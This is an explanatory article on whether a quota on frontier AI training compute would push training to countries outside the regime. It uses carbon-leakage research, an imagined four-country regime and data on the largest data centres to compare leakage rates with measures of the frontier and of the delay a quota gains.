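# Leakage of Frontier AI Training to Countries Outside a Compute Quota Regime

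## Compute quotas and the countries outside them

A compute quota is a limit on the computing power that a licensed AI developer may use for training in a given period. Several writers on AI policy have proposed such limits to slow or steer the development of the most capable systems. A quota binds only developers under the law of the countries that adopt it, so some of the training it prevents there may take place in other countries instead. Economists who study carbon pricing call the equivalent effect leakage, as when a carbon price leads a factory at home to burn less coal and a factory abroad to burn more. No government has adopted a compute quota, so any claim about its effects is an inference from a model or from the record of other policies, chiefly carbon pricing and controls on chip exports.

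### Training, inference and FLOP

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, its parameters. In training, computers run the model over enormous amounts of data and keep adjusting those numbers so that its predictions improve. The developer then puts copies of the finished model to work on users' requests, and this use is inference, or serving. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe training as the most compute-intensive part of development. One answer to one user costs almost nothing by comparison, but the answers add up. The research group Epoch AI estimates who uses the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute in 2025 at roughly half inference and half research and training. A quota on training would leave the first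 half alone. (The reverse is possible too: the annual cap that Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose covers inference and not training.)

Compute quotas are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a basic step of arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer executes over the whole training process. This total is different from a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. An A100, an older data-centre chip from Nvidia, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at full speed comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

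OpenAI trained GPT-1 in 2018 with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, according to *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026). A single A100 could do that much computation in less than a day. Bhatia's figures are 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, from 2023, and nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra, from 2026. Astra's training would take the same chip about 100,000 years. These figures are estimates, since the large developers do not publish the details. Before Astra, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

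Developers shorten the 100,000 years by using many chips at once. Extending the run helps little, because the chips and methods become outdated, and Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. The chips also have to exchange results throughout the run, which is why, as Sastry and colleagues explain, developers usually concentrate them in large data centres, where communication is more efficient. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas for Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s (the H100 is the A100's successor and the usual unit of comparison), and a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build.

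A compute quota is conceivable because frontier training needs so much hardware. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms, because large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can refuse buyers, auditors can count operations, and very few firms make the chips. For the same reason, frontier training can leak only to a country that already has a large cluster, or to one that can obtain the chips and spend a couple of years building a data center for them.

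### What a licence and a quota would limit

A licence here is a government's permission to train models above some size, with the conditions attached to it. Existing laws that mention training compute use it to trigger duties. Under the EU AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A company that meets these duties may train a model of any size. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting duties for models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter, but warn that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a model needs, because it is a crude proxy for risk. A quota would rely on compute much more heavily than these thresholds do.

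The simplest quota limits the compute used in a single training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements that set this limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with lower thresholds for licensing or monitoring. By Bhatia's estimates, the strictest limit would have ruled out GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and the loosest would have just allowed Astra. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes the loosest limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, and adds a separate limit on inference speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also relies on FLOP thresholds, under a coalition that the United States and China would lead, but concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist.

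Under a yearly total, a company with an allowance of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP may use it on one run or on thirty runs of 10²⁶, but it must stop training when the allowance runs out. Under a single-run limit of 10²⁷, the same company could train any number of models at the limit. A regime meant to limit both the size of the largest model and the total volume of training would therefore need a single-run limit for the first and a yearly total for the second. A similar choice arises in the wider debate on AI law, where a proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, would regulate large developers rather than individual models.

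A quota on yearly compute has to define which compute counts. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. A quota on final runs would therefore have missed most of it, while a quota on all research compute would also restrict much ordinary research. Developers also give a model additional training after its main run. Heim and Koessler would not count this training, partly because it usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, but a recital of the EU AI Act would include it. The 1% figure dates from before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a quota that ignored this stage today would probably miss a large amount of compute.

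Growth in training compute is a bigger difficulty, and carbon regulators have faced nothing like it. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If developers would otherwise keep to that trend, a cap at this year's level would allow them a fifth of the compute they want next year and a twenty-fifth the year after. Better algorithms would partly offset this, since they let a developer train a more capable model with the same FLOP. Even so, a fixed cap would become more restrictive very quickly, and developers would have more and more to gain by training outside the quota countries.

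### Cap-and-trade, for carbon and for compute

The standard way to divide a cap among firms is cap-and-trade, and the best-known example is the EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005. The EU sets a ceiling on the total emissions of the power stations and factories it covers, and issues allowances up to that ceiling. Firms buy allowances at auction or receive some free, and each year a firm must hand in one for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted. Firms can also trade allowances with each other. If an allowance costs €60, a power company that can cut a tonne for €20 will do so and sell the allowance, and a steelmaker that would have to spend €90 to cut a tonne will buy it. Total emissions stay within the cap, and the cuts are made by the firms that can make them at the lowest cost.

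In February 2026 the World Economic Forum published *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, in which the economist Joel Christoph, listed as a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposed a version of this for compute. He takes encouragement from Europe's carbon market, where regulators at first issued too many permits, the price crashed, and critics wrote the scheme off. Regulators then tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%, though the cap was not the only cause.

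Christoph's regulator would use compute thresholds and related signs of capability to decide which training runs count as high-stakes, then cap the total compute for those runs in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits denominated in units of compute. Independent evaluations of a developer's safeguards and of the risk of misuse would set a multiplier on the number of permits it must hold. The regulator would enforce the system through random audits and escalating penalties. Christoph wants these to make compliance cost less than evasion, without the regulator having to police every run in real time.

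He gives no numbers for the multiplier, but an invented example shows how it would work. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer with a multiplier of 0.5 needs permits for 5 × 10²⁶, and a developer with a multiplier of 2 needs permits for 2 × 10²⁷. The multiplier is meant to save developers money when they do good safety work, but this also loosens the cap. If each developer uses C FLOP and has a multiplier m, the scheme limits the sum of m × C across developers rather than the sum of C. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, total compute could reach twice the number of permits. To keep a firm ceiling on FLOP, a regulator would have to withdraw permits as the multipliers fell.

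Christoph acknowledges limits to the carbon-market analogy, including that compute is not itself a harm and that carbon markets took years to calibrate. He also notes that a regulator would have trouble saying which runs are high-stakes, that developers might split a large run into pieces below the threshold, and that monitoring might turn into surveillance of private innovation. He does not list the risk that developers move runs to another country. The article does discuss other countries, as places where auction revenue could pay for audit capacity and as partners that could recognise one another's audits. But making compliance cheaper than evasion does not address developers that train lawfully abroad, because they are doing neither.

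### An imagined regime

There is no real case to study, so this section uses a hypothetical one. Four countries that host most of the world's advanced AI chips agree on a quota, and four companies under their jurisdiction hold licences for frontier training. The quota caps the total compute these companies can use each year on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and they may trade their shares. In the first year, the companies would together use 10 × 10²⁷ FLOP on such runs without the quota, but the cap allows them 6 × 10²⁷. A fifth country does not join. It has good engineers, plenty of electricity, large data centres and one or two AI developers of its own, and its law sets no limit on training.

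These proportions are close to the real ones. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's survey of top frontier developers covers only five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that those five together probably still used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so others hold a great many chips.

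How well a country with a tenth of the world's compute can do frontier training depends on how much of that compute is in one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its capacity at roughly 100,000 H100s, just 7% of that of Colossus 2. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training. Assuming, perhaps generously, that the site achieved 40% of that in practice, it would need about nine months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. On paper, a single site of this size could therefore match Astra's training run if it did nothing else during that time.

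### Leakage and cheating

Leakage is training that takes place in the fifth country only because of the cap. Training is growing everywhere, so an increase there is not necessarily all leakage. Suppose that developers in the fifth country used 0.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the year before the quota and 1.5 × 10²⁷ in its first year, but would have reached 1 × 10²⁷ that year without it. Leakage is then 0.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, rather than the full increase of 1.3 × 10²⁷. Dividing leakage by the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the cap removes inside the regime gives a leakage rate of 12.5%. Nobody can observe how much training the fifth country would have done without the cap, so that figure has to come from a model or from a comparison with another case.

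Leakage in this sense is lawful, unlike cheating. A licensee cheats if it under-reports its FLOP, runs an undeclared cluster, or splits one large run into several small ones to stay under 10²⁶. This breaks the law of a member country, which can fine the licensee or revoke its licence if an inspector finds evidence. An inspector with full access to a country outside the regime would have no violation to report. Even if that country trained a model in secret, it would break no agreement, because it never accepted the quota.

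Whether a training run counts as leakage or cheating can depend on how the members write the licence. A licensee might, for example, rent a data centre in the fifth country and train there beyond its quota. That run is leakage if the licence covers only training on member territory, but cheating if it covers everything the company does anywhere. In the second case, the company would have to give up the licence, and presumably leave its home country, before it could lawfully do the run.

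Aguirre's draft in *Keep the Future Human* has an even broader scope. As a first step, the US government would ask for a pause on new training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP by companies that are based in the United States, do business there, or use chips manufactured there. A foreign developer with no American customers and no American-made chips could still train above that threshold. To address that case, Aguirre proposes that the United States press other countries that host AI development to take similar steps, and tell them that it may lift its own pause if they refuse.

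## The leakage rate, for carbon and for frontier training

### The rate and its baseline

The 12.5% leakage rate in the imagined regime is one change divided by another, and economists calculate the rate for carbon in the same way. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, give the usual formula. If M stands for the members' emissions and N for the non-members', it is:

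L = (N₁ − N₀) / (M₀ − M₁)

Subscript 1 marks a year with the policy, and subscript 0 marks the same year without it. At a rate of 0%, world emissions fall by the full amount of the members' cut. At 100%, the increase elsewhere cancels the cut, and above 100% the policy raises world emissions. The rate is negative if the policy also reduces emissions in non-member countries.

Statisticians can count N₁ and M₁ but have to estimate N₀ and M₀, and the rate is sensitive to the estimate. The 12.5% assumes that developers in the fifth country would have used 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP without the quota. The rate is 17.5% if the true figure was 0.8 × 10²⁷, and 7.5% if it was 1.2 × 10²⁷. A 20% error in the baseline would be large for a steel industry, whose output changes slowly, but training compute that grows fivefold a year grows by 20% in about six weeks.

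The members' own reduction must also be measured against a baseline, which for carbon is an estimate of what emissions would have been without the policy. Christoph's figure of 47% for Europe's carbon market is simply a fall over time, so it doesn't belong in a leakage rate. *Europe’s emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, does use such a baseline, and reports that the market reduced EU emissions by 14–16% between 2005 and 2020. The two figures do not cover the same emissions, so the gap between them means little.

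The baseline also includes what other countries do. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020), which uses a model of Denmark, puts the leakage rate of a Danish carbon tax at around 70% and attributes this to EU climate policies. The shared European cap is a likely reason, because when a Danish plant needs fewer allowances, a plant in another EU country can buy them and emit more. Likewise, if one member of a tradeable compute quota regime restricted its own developers beyond the quota, developers in other members could buy the unused shares, and total compute use inside the regime would hardly change.

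### What models of carbon leakage predict

Most published leakage rates come from economic models, usually computable general equilibrium (CGE) models. A CGE model divides the world into regions and industries that buy from one another, and solves for the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. The modeller runs it once without the carbon policy and once with it, then compares emissions in the two runs. The run without the policy provides an exactly known baseline, but that baseline is only as accurate as the model. The estimated leakage rate depends heavily on the assumed Armington elasticities, which set how readily buyers switch between domestic and foreign versions of a product.

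Branger and Quirion collected 310 estimates of the carbon leakage rate from 25 modelling studies published between 2004 and 2012. The estimates typically lie between 5% and 25% without a border adjustment, with a mean of 14%, and between −5% and 15% with one, with a mean of 6%. The scenarios in the two groups also differ in other ways. In a regression that holds these other features constant, a border adjustment lowers the rate by about 6 percentage points.

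In the regression, the leakage rate also depends on which countries join and how the modeller represents trade. If the group of countries that cut emissions grows from Europe alone to the industrialised countries (without Russia) plus China, its share of world emissions rises from 15% to 71% and the leakage rate falls by about 7 percentage points. Replacing low Armington elasticities with high ones adds about 3.4 percentage points. The regression leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and most of that comes from differences between the models. For a 20% cut by Europe alone, the regression gives a leakage rate of 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 27%.

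A compute quota could require a much larger cut, such as the 40% cut in the imagined regime's first year. Carbon models differ on whether a larger cut would raise or lower the leakage rate. Branger and Quirion cite one model in which leakage rises from 15.3% to 21% as Europe's cut goes from 10% to 30%, and another in which it falls from 32% to 27%.

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a more recent review covering a wider range of models, found rates from −8% to 90% across 25 modelling studies. The mean was 27%, which the review describes as illustrative only. The mean is higher partly because the sample includes more models of single sectors, such as electricity. For example, a model of California's carbon market puts leakage at 45%, because power stations in neighbouring states can sell electricity into California.

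Both reviews found that leakage falls when more countries take part and when a scheme includes measures against it. In Chen and colleagues' regression, each additional 10% of world emissions under the scheme lowers the rate by nearly 5 points, several times the effect that Branger and Quirion found. Branger and Quirion also found that CGE models give rates about 6 points higher than other models, while Chen and colleagues found them 17 points lower. Because the results depend so much on the choice of models, a mean of 14% or 27% is a weak basis for predicting leakage in another industry.

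### What researchers have measured

Other economists have looked for leakage in the records of existing carbon markets. Chen and colleagues grouped these studies by where leakage might show up, excluded those with a medium or high risk of bias, and pooled the rest.

| Where leakage might appear | Studies pooled | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |
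| Electricity trade between US states | 4 | 0.22 (−0.03 to 0.46) |
| Emissions moved between sites of one firm | 4 | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Investment outside the scheme | 4 | 1.07 (0.54 to 1.59) |

These numbers are effect sizes, which indicate whether activity outside a scheme rose at all. They are not leakage rates, so 0.03 does not mean that 3% of the reduction leaked. Only the interval for investment clearly excludes zero, although coal-fired electricity generation, taken separately, also shows a small increase outside the US schemes.

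The early evidence from Europe is reassuring. *The impact of the EU emissions trading system on competitiveness* (Verde, 2020) surveyed the statistical studies of the European carbon market and found no evidence of significant leakage. It also notes that most of the evidence comes from 2005 to 2012, that effects vary between studies without a clear pattern, and that researchers had hardly examined long-term investment. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) tested whether multinationals had shifted emissions to their sites outside Europe. In data from 2007 to 2014 on 1,122 companies, 261 of them covered by the European market, it found no leakage, even in the sectors that the EU considered most at risk.

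Studies of Asian carbon markets have found both positive and negative leakage. In China's regional pilot markets, firms moved emissions to sister companies that the pilots did not cover. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, firms under the local carbon markets also reduced emissions at their unregulated sites, which is negative leakage.

*Environmental Policy and Investment Location* (D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, 2022), a working paper later published in *Energy Policy* (D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, 2025), covers 1,537 foreign investments in new or expanded plants between 2005 and 2012, worth €139 billion, by firms regulated under the European carbon market. Firms made 992 of these investments outside the market, but that alone isn't evidence of leakage, because China and the United States attract factories for many other reasons. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti therefore used each firm's past emissions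 to estimate how much energy its technology requires, and from this how much carbon costs would add to the costs of a new plant in each country. They then tested whether firms that expected higher costs were less likely to choose Europe.

They were, but the effect was small. The average allowance price in those years was €13.52. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti calculate that at €30, Europe would have lost €443 million of investment over the whole period, or 0.9%. When they replaced each firm's own energy use with the typical figure for its industry, the effect was no longer statistically detectable, because the responses to the carbon price came from a few very polluting firms that the typical figures didn't reflect. This would be a serious problem in studying frontier training, where there are only a handful of firms and a single decision to move could account for most of the leakage.

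Evidence from later years is less reassuring. *The pollution haven effect and investment leakage* covers 2013 to 2020, when the European carbon market had become stricter, and reports that investment and emissions moved to countries with weaker rules. Wang (2025), in *Carbon leakage through supply chain adjustments*, tested whether European industries buy more carbon-intensive inputs from eight large emerging economies when carbon policy unexpectedly tightens. The share of these inputs rose by about 0.2 percentage points, peaked after about two years and then returned to its earlier level. Wang did not measure the emissions involved, but the timing suggests that some firms bought abroad until they had adapted at home.

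Two OECD papers go further and estimate leakage rates from data. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) uses trade records for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. Across country-sector pairs, the median leakage rate is about 3% and the mean is 14%, so most pairs leak little and a few leak a great deal. The high rates are in small open economies and in sectors such as basic metals. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk* combines data on individual plants in 140 countries with trade data, and its rough calculation suggests that leakage offset around 13% of the emissions reductions in cement and steel.

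### Why the models predict more than the early studies found

The models and the measurements cover different effects. A CGE model adds up changes across the world economy, including the extra fuel that other countries burn when lower demand in the member countries makes it cheaper. A study of firms or trade flows leaves most of that out. But many models assume that capital cannot move between countries, so they miss the relocation of investment, which is where Chen and colleagues found the clearest effect. The means in Hemmerlé and colleagues' data and in Branger and Quirion's models are both 14%, but because of these differences they are not strong confirmation of each other.

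Economists also point to features of the early carbon markets, including their low prices. Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024), in *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing*, note that carbon prices were historically low when most researchers looked for leakage and found little. In Europe an allowance cost as little as €0.72 in 2007. Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, estimated leakage from changes in energy prices because carbon prices had varied so little. Low prices are only part of the explanation, though, since firms in China's pilot markets moved investment elsewhere within about three years at an average price of around $5 a tonne.

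Free allocation made the effective cost lower still. According to Bruegel, until 2012 European power companies and heavy industry received more free allowances than they needed to cover their emissions. A steelmaker in that position had little to gain by leaving. But D'Arcangelo and Galeotti calculate that without free allowances Europe would have lost only another €73 million of investment from 2005 to 2012, so the allowances were probably not the main reason companies kept building plants there.

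Heavy industry is also hard to move. Wang's reasons are high transport costs, large fixed investments in each plant, and the advantages of being near suppliers and customers. The economist Nicolas Koch, who studied German companies' investments abroad, told Clean Energy Wire that the effect was particularly small in energy-intensive sectors, where relocation is expensive. But many studies cover only the first few years of a scheme, and a company that has just rebuilt a blast furnace may wait a decade or more before deciding where to build the next one.

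These explanations apply only partly to frontier training, and the comparison is an inference because no quota exists. A quota that removed 40% of planned training would probably cost a licensee far more, relative to its business, than a €13 allowance cost a steelmaker. A data centre is no easier to move than a steelworks, but developers can rent one, and they need new chips every few years, so they choose locations more often. The delay before leakage appears would at first be similar to the delay in carbon leakage, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A low leakage rate in the first year of a quota would therefore be a poor guide to the rate in the third. Regulators who discover carbon leakage late lose a few years of reductions, whereas the compute for a frontier run would, on the recent trend, grow twenty-five-fold in the two years it takes to build the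 data centre.

### Why the same leakage rate can hide different outcomes

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a factory emits it, and each tonne adds to the others, so a single leakage rate is useful in climate policy. At a rate of 15%, the world gets 85% of the reduction that the members made. FLOP also add up, but the danger from AI may depend more on the largest run than on the total. Ten models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP each take as much compute as one trained with 10²⁷, but the single model would probably be more capable than any of the ten. Many proposals for international agreements limit single runs, which makes sense only if the size of a run matters in some such way.

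In the imagined regime, members cut their training from 10 × 10²⁷ to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a reduction of 4 × 10²⁷, and agree that no run may exceed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose developers in non-member countries respond by using 0.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP more for training than they otherwise would have. The leakage rate is then 0.6 divided by 4, or 15%, close to the average in the carbon models.

The extra 0.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP could be six runs of 10²⁶. If the non-members' other runs are no bigger, the largest run of the year still takes place inside the regime, where regulators can inspect it, and it is five times the size of any run outside. Or the extra FLOP could go into one run of 6 × 10²⁶. That run is 20% larger than anything the members allow, and the frontier has moved to a country that never accepted the quota. The leakage rate is 15% in both cases. (Both limits are below the nearly 10²⁷ FLOP of GPT-6 Astra,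 so "frontier" here means the largest run of that year. With better algorithms, a smaller run could still produce a more capable model than Astra.)

If S is the largest run that members allow, the leaked compute is enough for a larger run when the leakage rate L exceeds S / (M₀ − M₁). In the example, this critical rate is 0.5 divided by 4, or 12.5%. But the denominator grows quickly under a fixed cap. If the members' developers would otherwise have increased their training fivefold each year, to 50 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the second year, the cap removes 44 × 10²⁷ FLOP that year and the critical rate drops to 1.1%. In the third year it drops to 0.2%.

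A leakage rate of 3%, the median for carbon in Hemmerlé and colleagues' data, would then be dangerous. In the second year it would amount to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is more than twice the largest run inside the regime and about what a site like Huawei's at Horinger could compute in a year. A climate economist would be pleased with a policy that leaked 3%, but the same rate in frontier training might put the most capable new model in the world outside the regime.

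The frontier can move outside the quota regime even when the leakage rate is zero. If a developer in the fifth country had planned ten runs of 10²⁶ FLOP and combines them into one run of 10²⁷, the total there does not change, so there is no leakage. Or the developer may have already planned a run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the quota, which would have left it well behind the members' developers but now puts it ahead of them because the quota limits their runs.

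Location also matters because members can require evaluations and audits for a licensed run, while a run of the same size outside may have none. A non-member could have strict safety rules of its own, but if it does not, moving 10²⁶ FLOP of training there may increase the danger even though the world's total compute for training is unchanged. By contrast, moving a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions abroad does not change their effect on the climate.

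The total is still relevant. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI might prefer one large model held by one careful company to six smaller models held by six careless companies. Smaller runs also teach developers how to train better models, so six runs of 10²⁶ could prepare a developer for a much larger run the year after. Regulators would therefore need both the leakage rate and other figures.

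### Measuring the frontier

The simplest addition is the ratio of the largest run outside the regime to the largest run inside. In the example this is 0.2 with six small runs and 1.2 with one large run. A non-member's developers would have no duty to report their compute to the regime, but outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Where the length is unknown, the size of the largest known data centre gives a rough upper limit. The count also has to include runs below the quota's threshold, which is 10²⁶ FLOP in the imagined quota. Otherwise statisticians would miss all six small runs and report a leakage rate of zero.

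Compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, so regulators would also want to measure the capability gap between models trained inside and outside the quota regime. They could give the best models from each group the same tests and express the gap in time. If the best outside model now scores what the best inside model scored eight months ago, the gap is eight months. This measure would reflect better algorithms and heavy training after the main run, both of which a FLOP count can miss. It would be less reliable if developers trained their models for the tests or kept their best models private. A narrowing gap might also not be caused by leakage, since outside developers might have caught up without the quota.

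The most relevant measure of a quota meant to slow AI down is the delay it gains, which is how much later the world reaches a given level than it would have without the quota. F₀ is the largest training run there would have been without the quota, and F₁ is the largest run anywhere with it. If frontier runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year, the delay in years is ln(F₀/F₁) / ln 5. Suppose F₀ is 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the first year of the example.

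| First year of the quota | Six extra runs of 10²⁶ | One extra run of 6 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage rate | 15% | 15% |
| Largest run inside the regime | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Largest run outside | 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Ratio of outside to inside | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Delay gained | 10 months | 9 months |

By this measure, the single large run does surprisingly little harm in the first year. The quota still holds the world's largest run to less than a third of what it would have been, and moving the frontier abroad shortens the delay from the quota by about a month. Like the leakage rate, this measure depends on a baseline that nobody can observe, and it counts only compute. If developers found better algorithms faster than they would have without the quota, the true delay would be shorter.

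Leakage shortens the delay much more in the second year. Without a quota, the largest run would then be 10²⁸ FLOP. If no outside run exceeds the members' limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the delay grows to 22 months. But if the outside developer with the large run expands fivefold, as the members' developers would have done, its next run is 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the delay is still nine months, even though the members' largest run is now 95% smaller than it would have been.

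## Whether licensed developers would move abroad

The most direct form of leakage would be for a licensed developer to leave and train its models in a country outside the regime. No developer has done this to escape a limit on compute, since no such limit exists. For one to do so, four things would have to be true:

1. The cap costs the developer more than moving would.
2. The developer can take its chips, staff, money and model weights (the trained parameters) with it, or replace them.
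3. Its home government lets it go.
4. The new host stays outside the regime.

If any of these is false, the company either stays at home or leaves and soon faces the same cap again. But a training run is much easier to move than a company, so a regime that kept every developer at home could still lose training to foreign data centres.

### Warnings from industry

In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs listed among China's advantages an "ability to benefit from regulatory arbitrage" created by the laws of individual American states (Lehane, 2025). The term usually refers to companies moving business to wherever the rules are lightest, but Lehane argues that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so American companies bear most of the burden. If that is right, a quota would help developers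 in non-member countries, but the argument is not evidence that licensed developers would move abroad.

OpenAI came closer to a threat in May 2023, when Reuters reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it might leave the EU if regulation there was too strict. Because OpenAI is American, leaving would have meant giving up customers rather than moving its training, and it stayed. OpenAI now supports frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as a route to a national standard. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company had asked California to go further.

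The legal scholar Gilad Abiri thinks governments take such warnings too seriously. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that companies and politicians promote this belief because it serves their interests. One result was a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which passed the House of Representatives in May 2025 but never became law. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without the ban. Abiri replies that a lead gained by deregulating does not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules often help companies and that investment flows towards regulated markets.

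These are good reasons to discount a company's complaints about testing and reporting duties. They apply less well to a compute quota, which limits how much a company may train no matter how well regulators design it. The rapid catch-up that Abiri describes is also a problem for a quota. If a rival can close most of a gap in about a year while the leaders train freely, it could presumably overtake them sooner if a quota limited only the leaders.

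### What a developer would gain by leaving

The closest research on this question concerns carbon prices. *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?* (Schmid, Coroamă et al., 2025) examines whether Europe's carbon market pushes AI computing to other regions by making electricity more expensive. The Swiss consultancy INFRAS led the study for the German Environment Agency. Schmid and colleagues expect only moderate leakage, but they found no earlier studies of the subject and relied on company reports, interviews and economic reasoning.

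Their main reasons are that AI companies are growing so fast that they care more about getting computing capacity soon than about getting it cheaply, and that both they and the data centres can probably pass extra costs on to customers. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of a model, about 6% for GPT-4 and 4% for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The rise in the European carbon price between 2018 and 2021 added at most about 11% to the electricity costs of German data centres, which at a 6% share would raise the cost of developing a model like GPT-4 by less than 1%. One expert told the researchers that even the European energy crisis of 2022 and 2023 had not led to major shifts to data centres outside Europe. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that the time it takes to connect a data centre to power matters more to investors than energy costs or tax incentives.

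Losing 40% of its planned training would give a developer a much stronger reason to move than a 1% increase in costs. This reason would be stronger for developers that cared more about growth. A moratorium on new data centres is a closer parallel because it also limits a quantity. Schmid and colleagues list Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands among the places that have had one, and suggest that moratoriums may push data centres to less regulated areas. The DayOne Nusajaya data centre is in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait from Singapore. At 473 megawatts, it was fifth in the world by power in an earlier Epoch AI ranking. Its location is consistent with quantity limits causing relocation, but DayOne may have chosen Johor for other reasons.

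If developers can trade their quotas, the price gives a rough measure of how much they would gain by leaving. At a price of $100 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, a company that has to buy rights to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year would save $2 billion a year by training where no quota applies. It would leave if it expected these savings to exceed the costs of moving and doing business from the new country. Regulators could watch the price for an early sign of leakage. A limit on single runs would give no such signal, because no company could pay to exceed it.

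How much the cap hurts a developer also depends on whether its competitors face it. If all the leading developers face the same cap, none falls behind the others, and each can keep selling its existing models. A developer would gain most from leaving if all the others stayed, because it would then be the only one of them free to train larger models.

### Where the large clusters are

A developer that leaves needs somewhere to train. The five largest AI data centres known to Epoch AI are all in the United States:

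| Data centre | Owner | Power (megawatts) | Computing capacity (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The list could be missing a large foreign site. Epoch AI estimates that its database, in which most sites are American, covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%). But its separate estimates from customs records also place most capacity in the United States, with 72% there, 10% in China, and 18% in all other countries combined, whether or not they are members of the quota regime.

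The Gulf states plan to increase their share of that. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati company G42 with American partners. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion, and the first 200 megawatts are due to start operating this year. If their chips deliver as much computing per megawatt as those at Colossus 2, the first 200 megawatts will equal about 240,000 H100s, more than twice the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for Horinger, they would need about four months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra's training took. In Saudi Arabia, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), the state-backed company Humain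 plans more than 6 gigawatts.

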